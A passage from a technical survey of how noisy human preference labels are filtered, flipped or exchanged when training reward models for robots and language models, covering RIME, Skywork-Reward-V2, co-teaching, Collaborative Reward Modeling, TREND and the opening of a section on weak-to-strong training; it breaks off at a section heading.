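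A direct comparison with PEBBLE is also more favourable to RIME. The paper's tables give average returns for both learners under seven types of patterned noise at four noise rates, or 28 comparisons per robot. RIME was ahead in 20 on Walker and 24 on Quadruped, but only 10 on HalfCheetah. On the robot-arm tasks it was ahead in 39 of 48. Patterned noise reduced RIME's advantage and sometimes eliminated it, but the full method still beat PEBBLE in most settings.

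RIME handled some patterns of error even better than random errors. On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, its return was 1,238 with uniform noise and 2,907 with magnitude noise. On Walker with 30% wrong, its return rose from 363 to 625. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognise errors concentrated on one kind of movement. PEBBLE showed no comparable gain. Its return on Button Press was about 240 with uniform noise and 250 with magnitude noise, and on Walker it fell from 535 to 209. This supports their explanation, because the difference must come from something in RIME, and the filter is a likely candidate. If the model learns the right ranking from other clips, errors that all fall on one kind of clip will look surprising, and RIME will drop them together.

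Adversarial noise was easier for RIME than uniform noise on Walker at all four noise rates, but harder on HalfCheetah at every rate, and at 40% it reduced RIME's return there to 26. The combination of margin and magnitude noise was harder than uniform noise in all 12 comparisons on the walking and running robots, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues tuned the combination for each robot and noise rate. Every other type was easier than uniform noise in at least one comparison.

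### Wrong labels accepted or correct labels rejected

A low final return can mean that RIME trained on too many wrong labels or that it discarded too many correct ones. A stricter filter would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Li and colleagues call a type of noise harder to detect if RIME's return is lower with it than with uniform noise. That definition assumes the lower return comes from wrong labels that passed the filter.

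With margin noise, many wrong labels surely passed RIME's filter. When the model gives two clips nearly equal scores, either label has a loss of about 0.69. RIME's threshold on the Walker task settled at 0.97, so the filter would keep either one.

Yet PEBBLE trains on every wrong label it receives, so accepting wrong labels alone cannot explain why RIME did worse than PEBBLE. The two failures may reinforce each other: after RIME accepts wrong labels on close pairs, the model becomes confident in the wrong ranking, and the filter then rejects correct labels on similar clips. PEBBLE would train on those correct labels.

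This explanation fits the collapse on HalfCheetah, but the comparison with PEBBLE is flawed under margin noise, the most relevant case. Margin noise depends on the learner's own reward model, so RIME and PEBBLE received wrong labels on different pairs. On HalfCheetah, RIME was ahead of PEBBLE in 7 of 12 comparisons when the type of noise did not depend on the reward model, but in only 3 of 16 when it did. The filter may have entrenched errors, or the noise may have mislabeled more important pairs for RIME. The warm start is another difference between the two learners.

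Li and colleagues came closer to separating the failures with another test on Walker. They gave RIME the noise rate and had it ignore the pairs most likely to be mislabeled under similarity noise. This version consistently outperformed ordinary RIME. A version without the noise rate, which used only the half of the pairs least likely to be mislabeled, still did better than ordinary RIME at 30% and 40% noise. RIME must therefore have been accepting harmful labels in this setting. The test does not show whether it was also rejecting useful ones.

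Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report how many correct labels RIME dropped or flipped. Experimenters could easily count these in simulations, because they know which labels they reversed. They could record how many correct labels RIME rejected in each round, how many of those contradicted a mistake in the model, and how many RIME later readmitted. A matching run with the thresholds switched off would complete the test for entrenchment.

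A later method reduces the need to guess which failure has occurred. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) get most of their labels from an AI model that compares images with a written description of the task, and screen them with RIME's two thresholds. People then rejudge a random sample of the labels between the thresholds, so some corrections that RIME would have dropped can reach the reward model. On five robot-arm tasks, this matched or exceeded the success rates of existing methods with as little as half the human labelling. But labels above the upper threshold are still flipped and used in training without a human check, even though a mistaken model is most confident in those cases.

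## Cleaning preference data for language models with reward models

RIME has to check its labels for mistakes while it is still learning from them. Developers of language models usually have the whole dataset before training starts, so they can train a reward model on every label, use its scores to look for mistakes, and train a second reward model on the cleaned data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, includes one that removes or flips the 10% to 40% of labels that a reward model's scores support least. Its main results use whichever percentage worked best, which developers could find only by testing on labels they already trust.

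### Ten reward models and one dataset

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the same labels in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the score of the answer the annotator rejected from the score of the one the annotator chose, then averaged the difference over the ten models. They call this average the preference strength. If it is negative, the models scored the rejected answer higher on average.

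About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. In one pair, with a strength of −5.86, the annotator had preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study tips. In another, with a strength of almost zero, both answers asked what kind of running programme the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a new reward model from scratch on each group. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on validation pairs. Those trained on the next two groups were about 50% accurate, and the other six groups produced useful models. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and retrained, validation accuracy improved, though they show the gain only in charts.

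They concluded that most labels in the lowest 20% were wrong. But accuracy below 50% shows only that those labels point the opposite way from most of the validation labels. If a minority of annotators consistently had different preferences, their labels would also fall in the lowest groups, and flipping those labels would raise accuracy just as well.

A check with GPT-4 gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 judge them. It agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the highest group, 54.4% in a group with strength near zero, and 16.4% in the lowest. A very low strength therefore usually indicates a label that another judge would reverse.

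However, this check doesn't justify flipping 20% of labels, because the lowest 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set. Only a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, so the lowest fifth must have included many pairs with strengths not far below zero. Near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the original label slightly more often than not, so flipping those labels could reverse about as many correct labels as wrong ones.

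Wang and colleagues also compared the cleaned reward models with an ordinary one on three sets of validation labels: the original human labels, GPT-4's labels, and the pairs on which the two agreed. The cleaned models performed more consistently across the three sets, but the ordinary model did better on the original labels. Wang and colleagues attribute that advantage to overfitting the noise. Yet the validation pairs were not in the training data, so memorising individual wrong labels could not have helped. The ordinary model must have learned some pattern in the annotators' choices that flipping labels weakened. That pattern could be a common error, such as favouring long answers, or a real preference.

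### An error that all ten models share

Averaging over ten models cancels out mistakes that depend on the order of training, but not mistakes that come from the data or from the language model on which all ten were built. Arpit and colleagues trained image classifiers from 100 different starting points, and the classifiers got many of the same examples wrong. Wang and colleagues' reward models differed less from one another than those classifiers did.

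In the worked example, 80% of people prefer B, but the model gives A a probability of 0.82. Cleaning the labels after a full round of unfiltered training helps here. If there are enough labels for this comparison, that training lowers the probability of A to 0.2 before anyone scores the labels. The A labels then have a strength of −1.4, and flipping them keeps B ranked above A.

If such comparisons are rare, training on other pairs may keep all ten models at 0.82. Every B label then has a strength of −1.5 in every model. Because the models agree perfectly, the B labels look like clear mistakes even though they are correct, and flipping them leaves only A labels. This does not yet entrench the error, since the unfiltered models had not corrected it either. It does entrench the error if longer training or a larger model would have learned from the original B labels.

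### Skywork-Reward-V2: cleaning 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage process to clean 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, with human checks guiding the reward models.

The first stage covers fewer than a million pairs and runs for eight rounds. People verify a set of "gold" labels, using search engines to check facts and a language model to run any code. In each round, a reward model is trained on other labels and then tested on the gold ones. For each gold pair the model gets wrong, the method fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unverified data. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the method fetches one. Several language models then label the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

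Small-loss selection discards labels where the model does badly, whereas this procedure collects more of them. In the worked example, one gold label for B could add eight similar comparisons. But the procedure finds only mistakes that the gold labels expose, so it would miss an error on a kind of answer that nobody has verified.

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work, using two tests:

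- **Agreement with the best reward model so far.** If this model gives a label a probability above 50%, the label passes without further checking. Language models rejudge the others, again with human-verified examples.
- **Agreement with a gold reward model.** This second model trains only on human-verified labels. To pass, a label must agree with it and also with either the best reward model or the language-model judges.

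Suppose the best reward model makes the mistake in the worked example. The wrong A labels then pass the first test, and only the correct B labels go to the language-model judges. If the gold reward model ranks the pair correctly, it rejects the A labels, and the B labels survive as long as the judges also choose B. If the gold model makes the same mistake, the B labels fail whatever the judges choose.

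About 26 million pairs remained after cleaning, and the main reward models train only on these. An experimental version also trains on pairs from the other 14 million, with their labels flipped. At eight billion parameters, the main model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks and the experimental model averaged 88.6. The best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

### What the human checks contributed

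Liu and colleagues reran the first stage without human guidance, using only the reward model and the language models to clean the data. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering and flipping, no human guidance | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtering, human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
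| Filtering and flipping, human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Cleaning the data without human guidance still gave slightly better average performance than not cleaning it. But flipping a label helps only if the original was wrong, and flipping added only 0.3 points without human guidance, compared with 4 points with it.

The quality of the human annotation mattered too. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. A written guideline for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2.

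Liu and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with the decisions to keep or flip a label, which gives an unusually direct estimate of false rejection. People agreed with only 57% and 61% of the flips made by two older Skywork reward models separately, so about four flips in ten reversed a label that people considered correct. Combining the two models did not help. Agreement was 60%, as one would expect if they made many of the same mistakes. The gold reward model, which was trained on human-verified labels, reached 88% by itself and 92% together with the best reward model. Training on those labels evidently helped more than adding a second, similar model.

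Even at 92%, every million flips would reverse about 80,000 labels that people agree with. The average does not show whether these reversals are scattered or concentrated on one kind of comparison. Liu and colleagues caution that not all the discarded pairs are wrong or useless, and recommend studying why the process removed them.

### Three other ways to judge a label

Other methods clean the data during training, and differ in what they consult besides the current model.

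ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, trains a language model directly on preference labels without using any other model. After each round of training, it filters out pairs with high loss, and a dropped pair can return in a later round. ROPO's loss function makes the filter more accurate. With it, 60% of the dropped pairs had flipped labels, compared with 34% with the ordinary DPO loss.

In Liang and colleagues' results, ROPO's loss helped more than its filter, though they call the filter the most effective part of the method. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, answers from a model trained with DPO beat a reference model's 82.7% of the time. Changing the loss raised this to 86.3%, and adding the filter raised it to 88.1%. At their usual setting, the loss would also correct the mistake in the worked example, because a B label has about 1.3 times the influence of an A label, so only the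 filter could make that mistake permanent.

SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, also considers similar texts. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. Here, the items are the labels and the model's predictions. The cost of matching the label for text $i$ to the prediction for text $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat{r}_j)$$

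where $z$ is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat{r}_j$ is the prediction, and $\ell$ is the loss. The method leaves out the labels that are most expensive to match. A correct label that contradicts the model's prediction for its own text can therefore survive if the model is right about a similar text.

Considering the predictions for similar texts helps with isolated mistakes. But if the model overrates all long, inaccurate answers, the predictions for similar texts are wrong too, and the correct labels are still penalized. The measure of similarity is also not fully independent, since in the experiments it came from an existing reward model. On HelpSteer, ordinary training explained 8.7% of the variation in the true labels. Selection based on predictions alone raised this to 27.9%, which was most of the gain, and also considering similar texts raised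 it to 30.8%.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if an adversary made wrong labels resemble a consistent preference. Ordinary feature-dependent noise can also create this resemblance without an adversary.

The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* keeps every pair but estimates the chance $\varepsilon$ that its label was flipped. The estimate depends on the lengths of the two answers, how probable the language model finds their wording, and how far apart it scores them. Only length is independent of the model in training. If $P$ is the model's probability for the label, the loss is

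$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)\big]$$

When $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half, the label pushes the model in the opposite direction, as if someone had flipped it.

The estimator and the language model learn together, which creates a new way for a mistake to persist. In the worked example, 20% of the labels favour A. One explanation is that 20% of people prefer A and no labels were flipped. Another is that the model's 82% is right and 97% of the labels were flipped:

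$$0.03 \times 0.82 + 0.97 \times 0.18 \approx 0.20$$

The two explanations fit the labels equally well. The estimator could learn the second from length alone, because A is much longer than B. If it does, the average update to the language model falls to zero and the mistake stays. The paper's proof that the estimator finds the right values assumes that the language model already predicts people's true preferences.

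The same flexibility lets the method correct label errors that a model would learn under ordinary training. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small language model trained this way ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the next best method. The test favored this method because the experimenters chose which labels to flip with the same type of formula that the estimator uses.

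### Disagreement that looks like noise

All these methods can mistake an unusual preference for an error. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts a pair where one answer plainly fails to follow instructions with a pair where annotators who value emotional support may reasonably choose differently from others. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, a reward model trained on all their labels will give the first answer a modest lead of 0.4 points. If a filter removes the minority's labels, the model will learn that everyone prefers the first answer, and the lead will keep growing during training.

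Some developers remove disputed pairs. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared the answers, and the developers discarded 15% of the samples because the students could not agree. The Skywork annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and followed a guideline for each pair instead of their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority views.

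Removing unreliable annotators can also change what a reward model learns from the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined people's ratings of how harmful content was. Annotators who rated more consistently tended to rate content as more harmful. Removing the least consistent annotators therefore raised the average rating, and it reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts when each prompt had only a few ratings. Developers who meant only to remove noise would also have made their definition of harm stricter. The inconsistent annotators did not belong to any particular demographic group. The stricter verdicts may be better, since consistent annotators may simply be more careful, but the paper leaves open whether removing the others would improve a reward model.

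In other data, different groups of annotators do tend to give different ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement on which comments are toxic, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators' demographics, especially age, helped predict their ratings. A filter that removed ratings that disagree with the majority would probably remove more from some age groups than from others. Agreement about the safety of chatbot answers was similarly low, at 0.24, but demographics predicted those ratings only weakly.

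Reward models may be unreliable in these cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward-model scores with average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.33 overall. The correlation fell to nearly zero among the answers on which pairs of annotators disagreed most often. It showed no such drop when the researchers instead selected answers by the share of annotators outside the majority, so the result depends on how one measures disagreement.

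The case for filtering is that many of the labels it rejects are mistakes. It is hard to think of a value that would lead someone to prefer "That's a tough one" to study tips. About three quarters of the Skywork pairs are objective, mostly questions about facts, mathematics or code. When people relabelled such pairs without language-model tools, they matched the verified labels only 81% of the time, and differences in taste can't explain many of those errors.

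Keeping contradictory labels can also cause problems. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn superficial features such as text formatting. Stating the relevant preference alongside each pair helped avoid this. When the preference is stated, two annotators who choose differently because one wants brevity and the other wants detail no longer contradict each other, so a filter should be less likely to reject either label.

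## Two or three reward models that choose data for one another

Other methods train two or three reward models together and have each one choose training examples for another, which is called peer selection. A confidently wrong model then no longer selects which corrections it trains on. This works only if the other model is not wrong about the same pairs. The older Skywork models made the same mistakes as each other, and using two of them to clean data was little better than using one.

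### Co-training: two views of a web page

Peer selection grew out of co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). They wanted to sort university web pages into types, such as faculty pages and course pages, with only a few labelled examples. Each page has two separate sources of evidence, or views, which are the words on the page and the words in links to it. "Research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member, and so does a link that reads "my advisor". Co-training trains one classifier on each view, and each classifier then labels new pages for the other.

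Blum and Mitchell proved that this can turn a classifier only slightly better than guessing into one as accurate as desired, without more human labels. The main condition is that the two views are independent once the page's true type is known. Suppose the link classifier mislabels 20% of faculty pages. If the views are independent, the mislabeled pages have the same kind of text as other faculty pages, so the errors have no pattern for the text classifier to learn, and they average out like uniform noise. But if the link classifier fails mostly on pages that mention seminars, the text classifier can learn the mistake.

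Even with independent views, the first classifier has to be better than guessing. The unlabelled pages fit the correct classification and its exact opposite equally well, so only the first classifier favours one over the other. If it were slightly worse than guessing, co-training would presumably arrive at the opposite classification, much as a reward model past the point of no return ends up ranking A first.

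Blum and Mitchell doubted that real web pages meet the independence condition, and noted that two identical views may provide no useful information. Reward models usually have nearly identical views, because they take the same answers as input and learn from the same labels.

### Co-teaching: two networks with the same view

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, adapted the idea to wrong labels, without the separate views. They trained two image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 images, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The networks keep every example at first, then drop a growing share over the first ten of 200 passes through the data, until that share equals the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew.

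The co-teaching paper compares its method to students checking one another's exam papers, since people find it hard to see their own errors. If a network selects its own training data, a wrongly chosen example directly strengthens the bias that led to its selection. In co-teaching, the example goes to another network with different biases, which may later give the example a high loss and leave it out.

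The table shows accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The self-filtering network is a version of MentorNet that chooses its own small-loss examples. Decoupling, an earlier method, trains two networks only on images that they classify differently.

| Wrong labels | No filter | Decoupling | Self-filtering | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.1% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
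| 50%, random | 66.1% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 45%, each digit mistaken for one other | 56.5% | 58.0% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

Self-filtering did much better than no filter, so any mistakes it entrenched were small compared with the errors it removed. Exchanging examples, as co-teaching does, added about one point of accuracy or less when the errors were random, and nearly seven when they followed a pattern. With patterned errors, the self-filtering network's accuracy also varied by 4.5 points between runs, compared with 0.2 for co-teaching. Early selection mistakes that grow in some runs but not others would produce this variation.

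Co-teaching did much worse than training without a filter on the imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, probably because both networks gave low probability to correct labels for the rare classes and so didn't select them for each other. Labeling errors that depend on the image may cause the same problem. *From Noisy Prediction to True Label* (Bae, Shin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that looks like a 5, which could mislead both an annotator and the two networks.

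### How a second model can rescue the first

In the worked example, the model starts by giving A a probability of 0.82. Its filter drops any label to which the model gives a probability below 0.25, so it removes every B label. We can add a second model that gives A a probability of 0.4 and have each model filter the other's labels.

The second model gives B a probability of 0.6, so it passes every label to the first, whose average push is −0.62, the same as without a filter. The first model does not pass the B labels to the second, so the second gets an average push of 0.12 towards A. After one update, the models' probabilities for A are 0.71 and 0.43. The first is now below the point of no return at 0.75, so it passes on the B labels too, and both models recover. The first ranks B ahead after three updates, as quickly as it would without a filter.

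If the second model also starts at 0.82, each model filters the B labels out of the other's data. Both drift towards A with a push of 0.036, the same as if each had filtered its own data.

The next table shows the answer each model ranks first in the end, with the first model's choice before the second's. In the last column, the two models share a filter based on the average of their probabilities.

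| Starting probabilities of A | Each filters its own data | They exchange data | They use their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 and 0.40 | A, B | B, B | B, B |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | A, B | B, B | A, A |
| 0.999 and 0.70 | A, B | A, A | A, A |
| 0.82 and 0.82 | A, A | A, A | A, A |

Exchanging data can rescue a model when averaging would not, because one very confident model can dominate an average. But an exchange can also spread a mistake. In the third row, the first model is so confident that it takes about eight updates to fall back below 0.75. Meanwhile, it sends the second model only A labels, and by the fifth update the second model has risen above 0.75 too. The second model would have recovered if it had filtered its own data.

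In most cases, then, the exchange fails when both models are past the line. If each has a 10% chance of starting there and their errors are independent, both will start there 1% of the time. This rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second model adds no protection. Arpit and colleagues' classifiers made overlapping mistakes, as did Wang and colleagues' ten reward models, which suggests that errors are seldom independent.

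### Why the models drift into agreement

Two models that start with different mistakes become more alike during training, because both fit the same labels and each learns only from examples the other selects as plausible. In the example, the models start at 0.82 and 0.40, and after four updates they are at 0.42 and 0.31. This is harmless for a comparison that both now get right. But once their predictions are nearly the same, each model selects almost the same examples for its peer as the peer would select for itself, so peer selection becomes self-filtering with twice the computation. If both models then misjudge a new kind of answer, neither is likely to correct the other. Robot learners are more exposed to this than image classifiers because their behaviour keeps changing.

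One response, Decoupling, trains two networks only on examples where their predictions differ, so they can't reinforce a prediction they already share. Han and colleagues object that wrong labels occur throughout the dataset, including among these examples, and that Decoupling has no way to remove them. Co-teaching+, a 2019 successor to Co-teaching, therefore has the networks find the examples on which they disagree and exchange only those with a small loss.

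In the worked example, training on disagreements would help the models that start at 0.82 and 0.40, but not two that both start at 0.82. The first pair rank the answers differently, so they would train on the comparison until both ranked B first. Two models at 0.82 agree, so they would skip it. Their mistake would not grow as it does with the dropping filter, but no number of B labels could correct it.

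Another response is to let the models develop separately for longer. The method in *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) trains each network alone until it stops improving, and only then has the networks choose data for one another. This proved more stable than adjusting how quickly the filter tightens. The long unfiltered phase also gives the networks time to memorise wrong labels, so the method adds a form of dropout to limit this.

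### Collaborative Reward Modeling

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) applied peer selection to language-model reward models. They first trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and recorded each pair's loss over several passes. Some pairs with a high average loss were plainly mislabeled, such as one in which advice on hiding evidence was marked as better than a refusal. A chatbot performed better when the reward model used to train it had learned from only the lower-loss half of the pairs, rather than from all of them.

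Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), trains two reward models together. Each pass through the data has three steps:

1. **Sort the pairs.** The method puts the pairs whose labels a model finds most probable first and the least probable last. This is the curriculum, meant to lead from easy comparisons to hard ones.
2. **Select within each batch.** Each reward model picks the pairs with the lowest loss. The method keeps 80% of each batch with 0% or 20% of labels flipped, and 70% with 40% flipped.
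3. **Exchange.** Each model trains on the pairs that the other one picked.

The second and third steps are essentially co-teaching, without the gradual increase in the share of data discarded. Sorting puts the labels that most contradict the sorting model in the last batches. Every batch loses the same share of its pairs, so even the last ones keep 70% or 80% of theirs. A filter that ranked the whole dataset at once would discard most of those contradicting labels, including the ones that would correct the model's mistakes.

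The curriculum is also meant to keep the two models equally capable. Zhang and colleagues argue that if one falls far behind, its selections are of little use to the other. This concern is reasonable, but the models also need to make different mistakes, and two models that learn the same material in the same order are more likely to share their errors.

### The test of self-filtering

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which a reward model filters its own data. They trained each version on HH-RLHF, with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped at random, and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

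| Version | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Self-filtering | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Curriculum, no peer selection | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Peer selection, no curriculum | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Both (CRM) | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

They attribute self-filtering's weak result to confirmation bias. If the self-filtering version used the curriculum, it differed from the version in the third row only in its filter, which lowered accuracy by 2.5, 2.2 and 3.9 points. This comparison would then be the closest any experiment has come to the test for entrenchment.

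However, Zhang and colleagues do not say outright that the self-filtering version used the curriculum. That is the natural reading, because they present it as a variant of the full method, but the conclusion depends on it. If that version had no curriculum, it should be compared with the standard reward model, and self-filtering raised accuracy by 4.7, 4.6 and 3.1 points. The result would then match the one on MNIST, where self-filtering was better than no filtering.

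Exchanging data has an advantage over self-filtering whether or not the self-filtering version had the curriculum. If it did, it should be compared with full CRM, which scored 5.8 to 6.8 points higher. If it did not, it should be compared with peer selection without the curriculum, which scored 3.7 to 4.7 points higher. Self-filtering and peer selection both choose labels with a low loss, so a preference for easy examples can't explain the difference.

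The reliability of these gaps is harder to judge because the scores come without error bars or a stated number of runs. As a rough idea of the variation, the two models in one CRM pair differed by 1.2 points on RewardBench (76.4 and 77.6) and by 2.7 points on RM-Bench, another test. A loss of 2 to 4 points from self-filtering is therefore only suggestive, but chance is a less likely explanation because the loss appeared at all three noise rates.

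The share of labels that CRM drops also matters. With 40% of labels flipped, it scored 74.4 when it dropped 30% of each batch, but only 69.8 when it dropped either 10% or 40%, which is below the 71.5 that the curriculum achieved without peer selection. The 40% drop rate matched the share of labels flipped, so even a correct estimate of the added noise did not give the best result. This may be because HH-RLHF has errors of its own, which make the true noise rate uncertain, or because a stricter filter rejects more correct labels.

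One of the standard model's scores may also be a copying error, because 66.53 appears both as its score with no flipped labels and as its score after training on UltraFeedback with 40% flipped. If the first figure is wrong, the gains over the standard model at 0% are unreliable, but the comparison between self-filtering and the curriculum still holds.

Random flips are the easiest errors for a filter to find. Feature-dependent errors would be a harder test of peer selection, because both reward models could learn them as a pattern, and probably of self-filtering too. Average scores also don't show whether the self-filtering model kept its early mistakes.

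### Where the gains appeared

CRM's gains were much larger on RewardBench than on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset it was trained on. With 40% of labels flipped, it beat the standard reward model by 9.9 points on RewardBench but by only 1.1 points on HH-RLHF, where it scored 61.1%. If the exchange had mainly protected the model from flipped labels, one would expect a clear gain on both. Adding peer selection to the curriculum also helped slightly less with 40% of labels flipped (2.9 points) than with none flipped (3.9 points). Some of the advantage may come from learning patterns that transfer better to new kinds of question, and some from removing errors that were already in HH-RLHF.

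Results were less even across categories. When Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels, CRM raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 71.8% to 74.6%. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.3% on reasoning questions but fell from 68.7% to 56.3% on safety questions, which test whether a reward model prefers a suitable refusal to a harmful answer. With 20% of labels flipped, CRM was 19 points behind on safety.

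Entrenchment could produce this result if labels favouring refusals were uncommon in UltraFeedback and both models gave them low probability. The curriculum could also be responsible, and CRM did not lose accuracy on safety when trained on Skywork's data. Category scores for the curriculum without peer selection would help to show whether entrenchment or the curriculum was the cause.

### Detecting noise, and combining different models

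Zhang and colleagues also measured how well CRM's losses identify wrong labels. They flipped 40% of a dataset's labels, trained the models, and examined the 40% of labels with the highest loss. With CRM, 83% of these had been flipped, compared with 78% with a standard reward model and the 40% expected in a random selection. A filter that dropped them all would therefore discard about 11% of the correct labels with CRM and 15% with the standard model. The standard model had no filter, so this comparison cannot show whether exchanging data detects errors better than self-filtering.

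Having two models does not by itself explain CRM's results. Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models separately on HH-RLHF and then combined their scores. The combination reached 68.8 on RewardBench, only 2.3 points above a single standard model, whereas the two CRM models averaged 77.0 when tested one at a time. But the curriculum alone scored 73.7, so it could account for more than half of that gap. Extra computation does not explain the gains either. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models that exchanged data scored 77.2, while a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.0 with about 90% as much training computation.

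Pairing reward models from different families should make their errors less alike, because families differ in architecture and earlier training. Mixed pairs outperformed standard reward models but did not always beat pairs from one family. In one comparison, a mixed pair scored 85.1 and a same-family pair scored 86.2. A mixed pair may include a weaker model that selects worse data, which could cancel out the benefit of greater independence. Random flips also leave little room for mixed pairs to help, since mixing families is most useful when one model would learn a false pattern that the other would not.

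### TREND: a three-way exchange for robots

*TREND* extends the exchange to three reward models for robots. The first selects labels for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first, each keeping the 60% with the lowest loss. To stop the models becoming alike, the method gives them different starting weights and shows them the data in different orders.

In the worked example, one sound model in the circle is enough for the other two to recover. If the first two models start at 0.82 and the third at 0.4, the third passes the B labels to the first. After one update, the first has recovered enough to pass them to the second, which falls below the point of no return on the next update. A majority vote would have dropped the B labels, because two of the three models reject them. The paper gives avoiding ties as one reason for using an odd number of models, but the models in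 the circle never vote. The advantage of adding a third model is another chance that at least one is right.

The robot experiments compared the circle with a version in which each reward model filtered its own labels. The task was Hammer, with 40% of labels wrong, and each result averages five runs. The circle had the highest success rate, and self-filtering came second, ahead of PEBBLE. This seems to contradict the interpretation that self-filtering did harm in the language-model test, but the full method also uses expert demonstrations of the task. If the self-filtering version had these and PEBBLE did not, they could explain the difference.

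With the circle in place, about 80% of the labels used for training on Hammer were correct, compared with 60% in the original data. Since the method kept 60% of all labels, it must have rejected about a fifth of the correct labels.

On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. Adding the three-way exchange raised the success rate to about 40%, and also adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration alone helped PEBBLE but did not produce strong performance. The robot first learns to imitate the expert, and demonstrations then make up half of each training batch, falling to a quarter as training continues. The demonstrations train the robot's behaviour directly, without passing through the label filter, so the reward models cannot filter out the expert's example even if all three share a mistake.

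The exchange also worked with errors that the experimenters had not chosen. In the Drawer Open task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash compared images of the robot and got 36% of the labels wrong. A learner trained on all of Gemini's labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while the full method reached about 90%. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and both methods struggled. When there are two possible answers, labels that are right only half the time carry no information on average, so three models cannot recover what people would have preferred by exchanging them.

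## Weak-to-strong training: when the model should overrule its labels

Two reward models that learn from the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much they can correct each other. A model that has already learned something about the task from another source can better detect wrong labels. In weak-to-strong training, a large pretrained model learns a task from the labels of a smaller, less accurate model. These labels are often wrong where the larger model is right, so the case for letting a model overrule its labels is strongest here.

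### Training a strong model on weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using small language models in place of the people. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

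They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. In a side experiment with images, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student scored 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 42%.

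Ordinary training on the weak labels worked best on 22 language tasks, each with two possible answers. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Some chess students did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. Results were poorest on reward modelling, which involved predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students there usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

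### The auxiliary confidence loss

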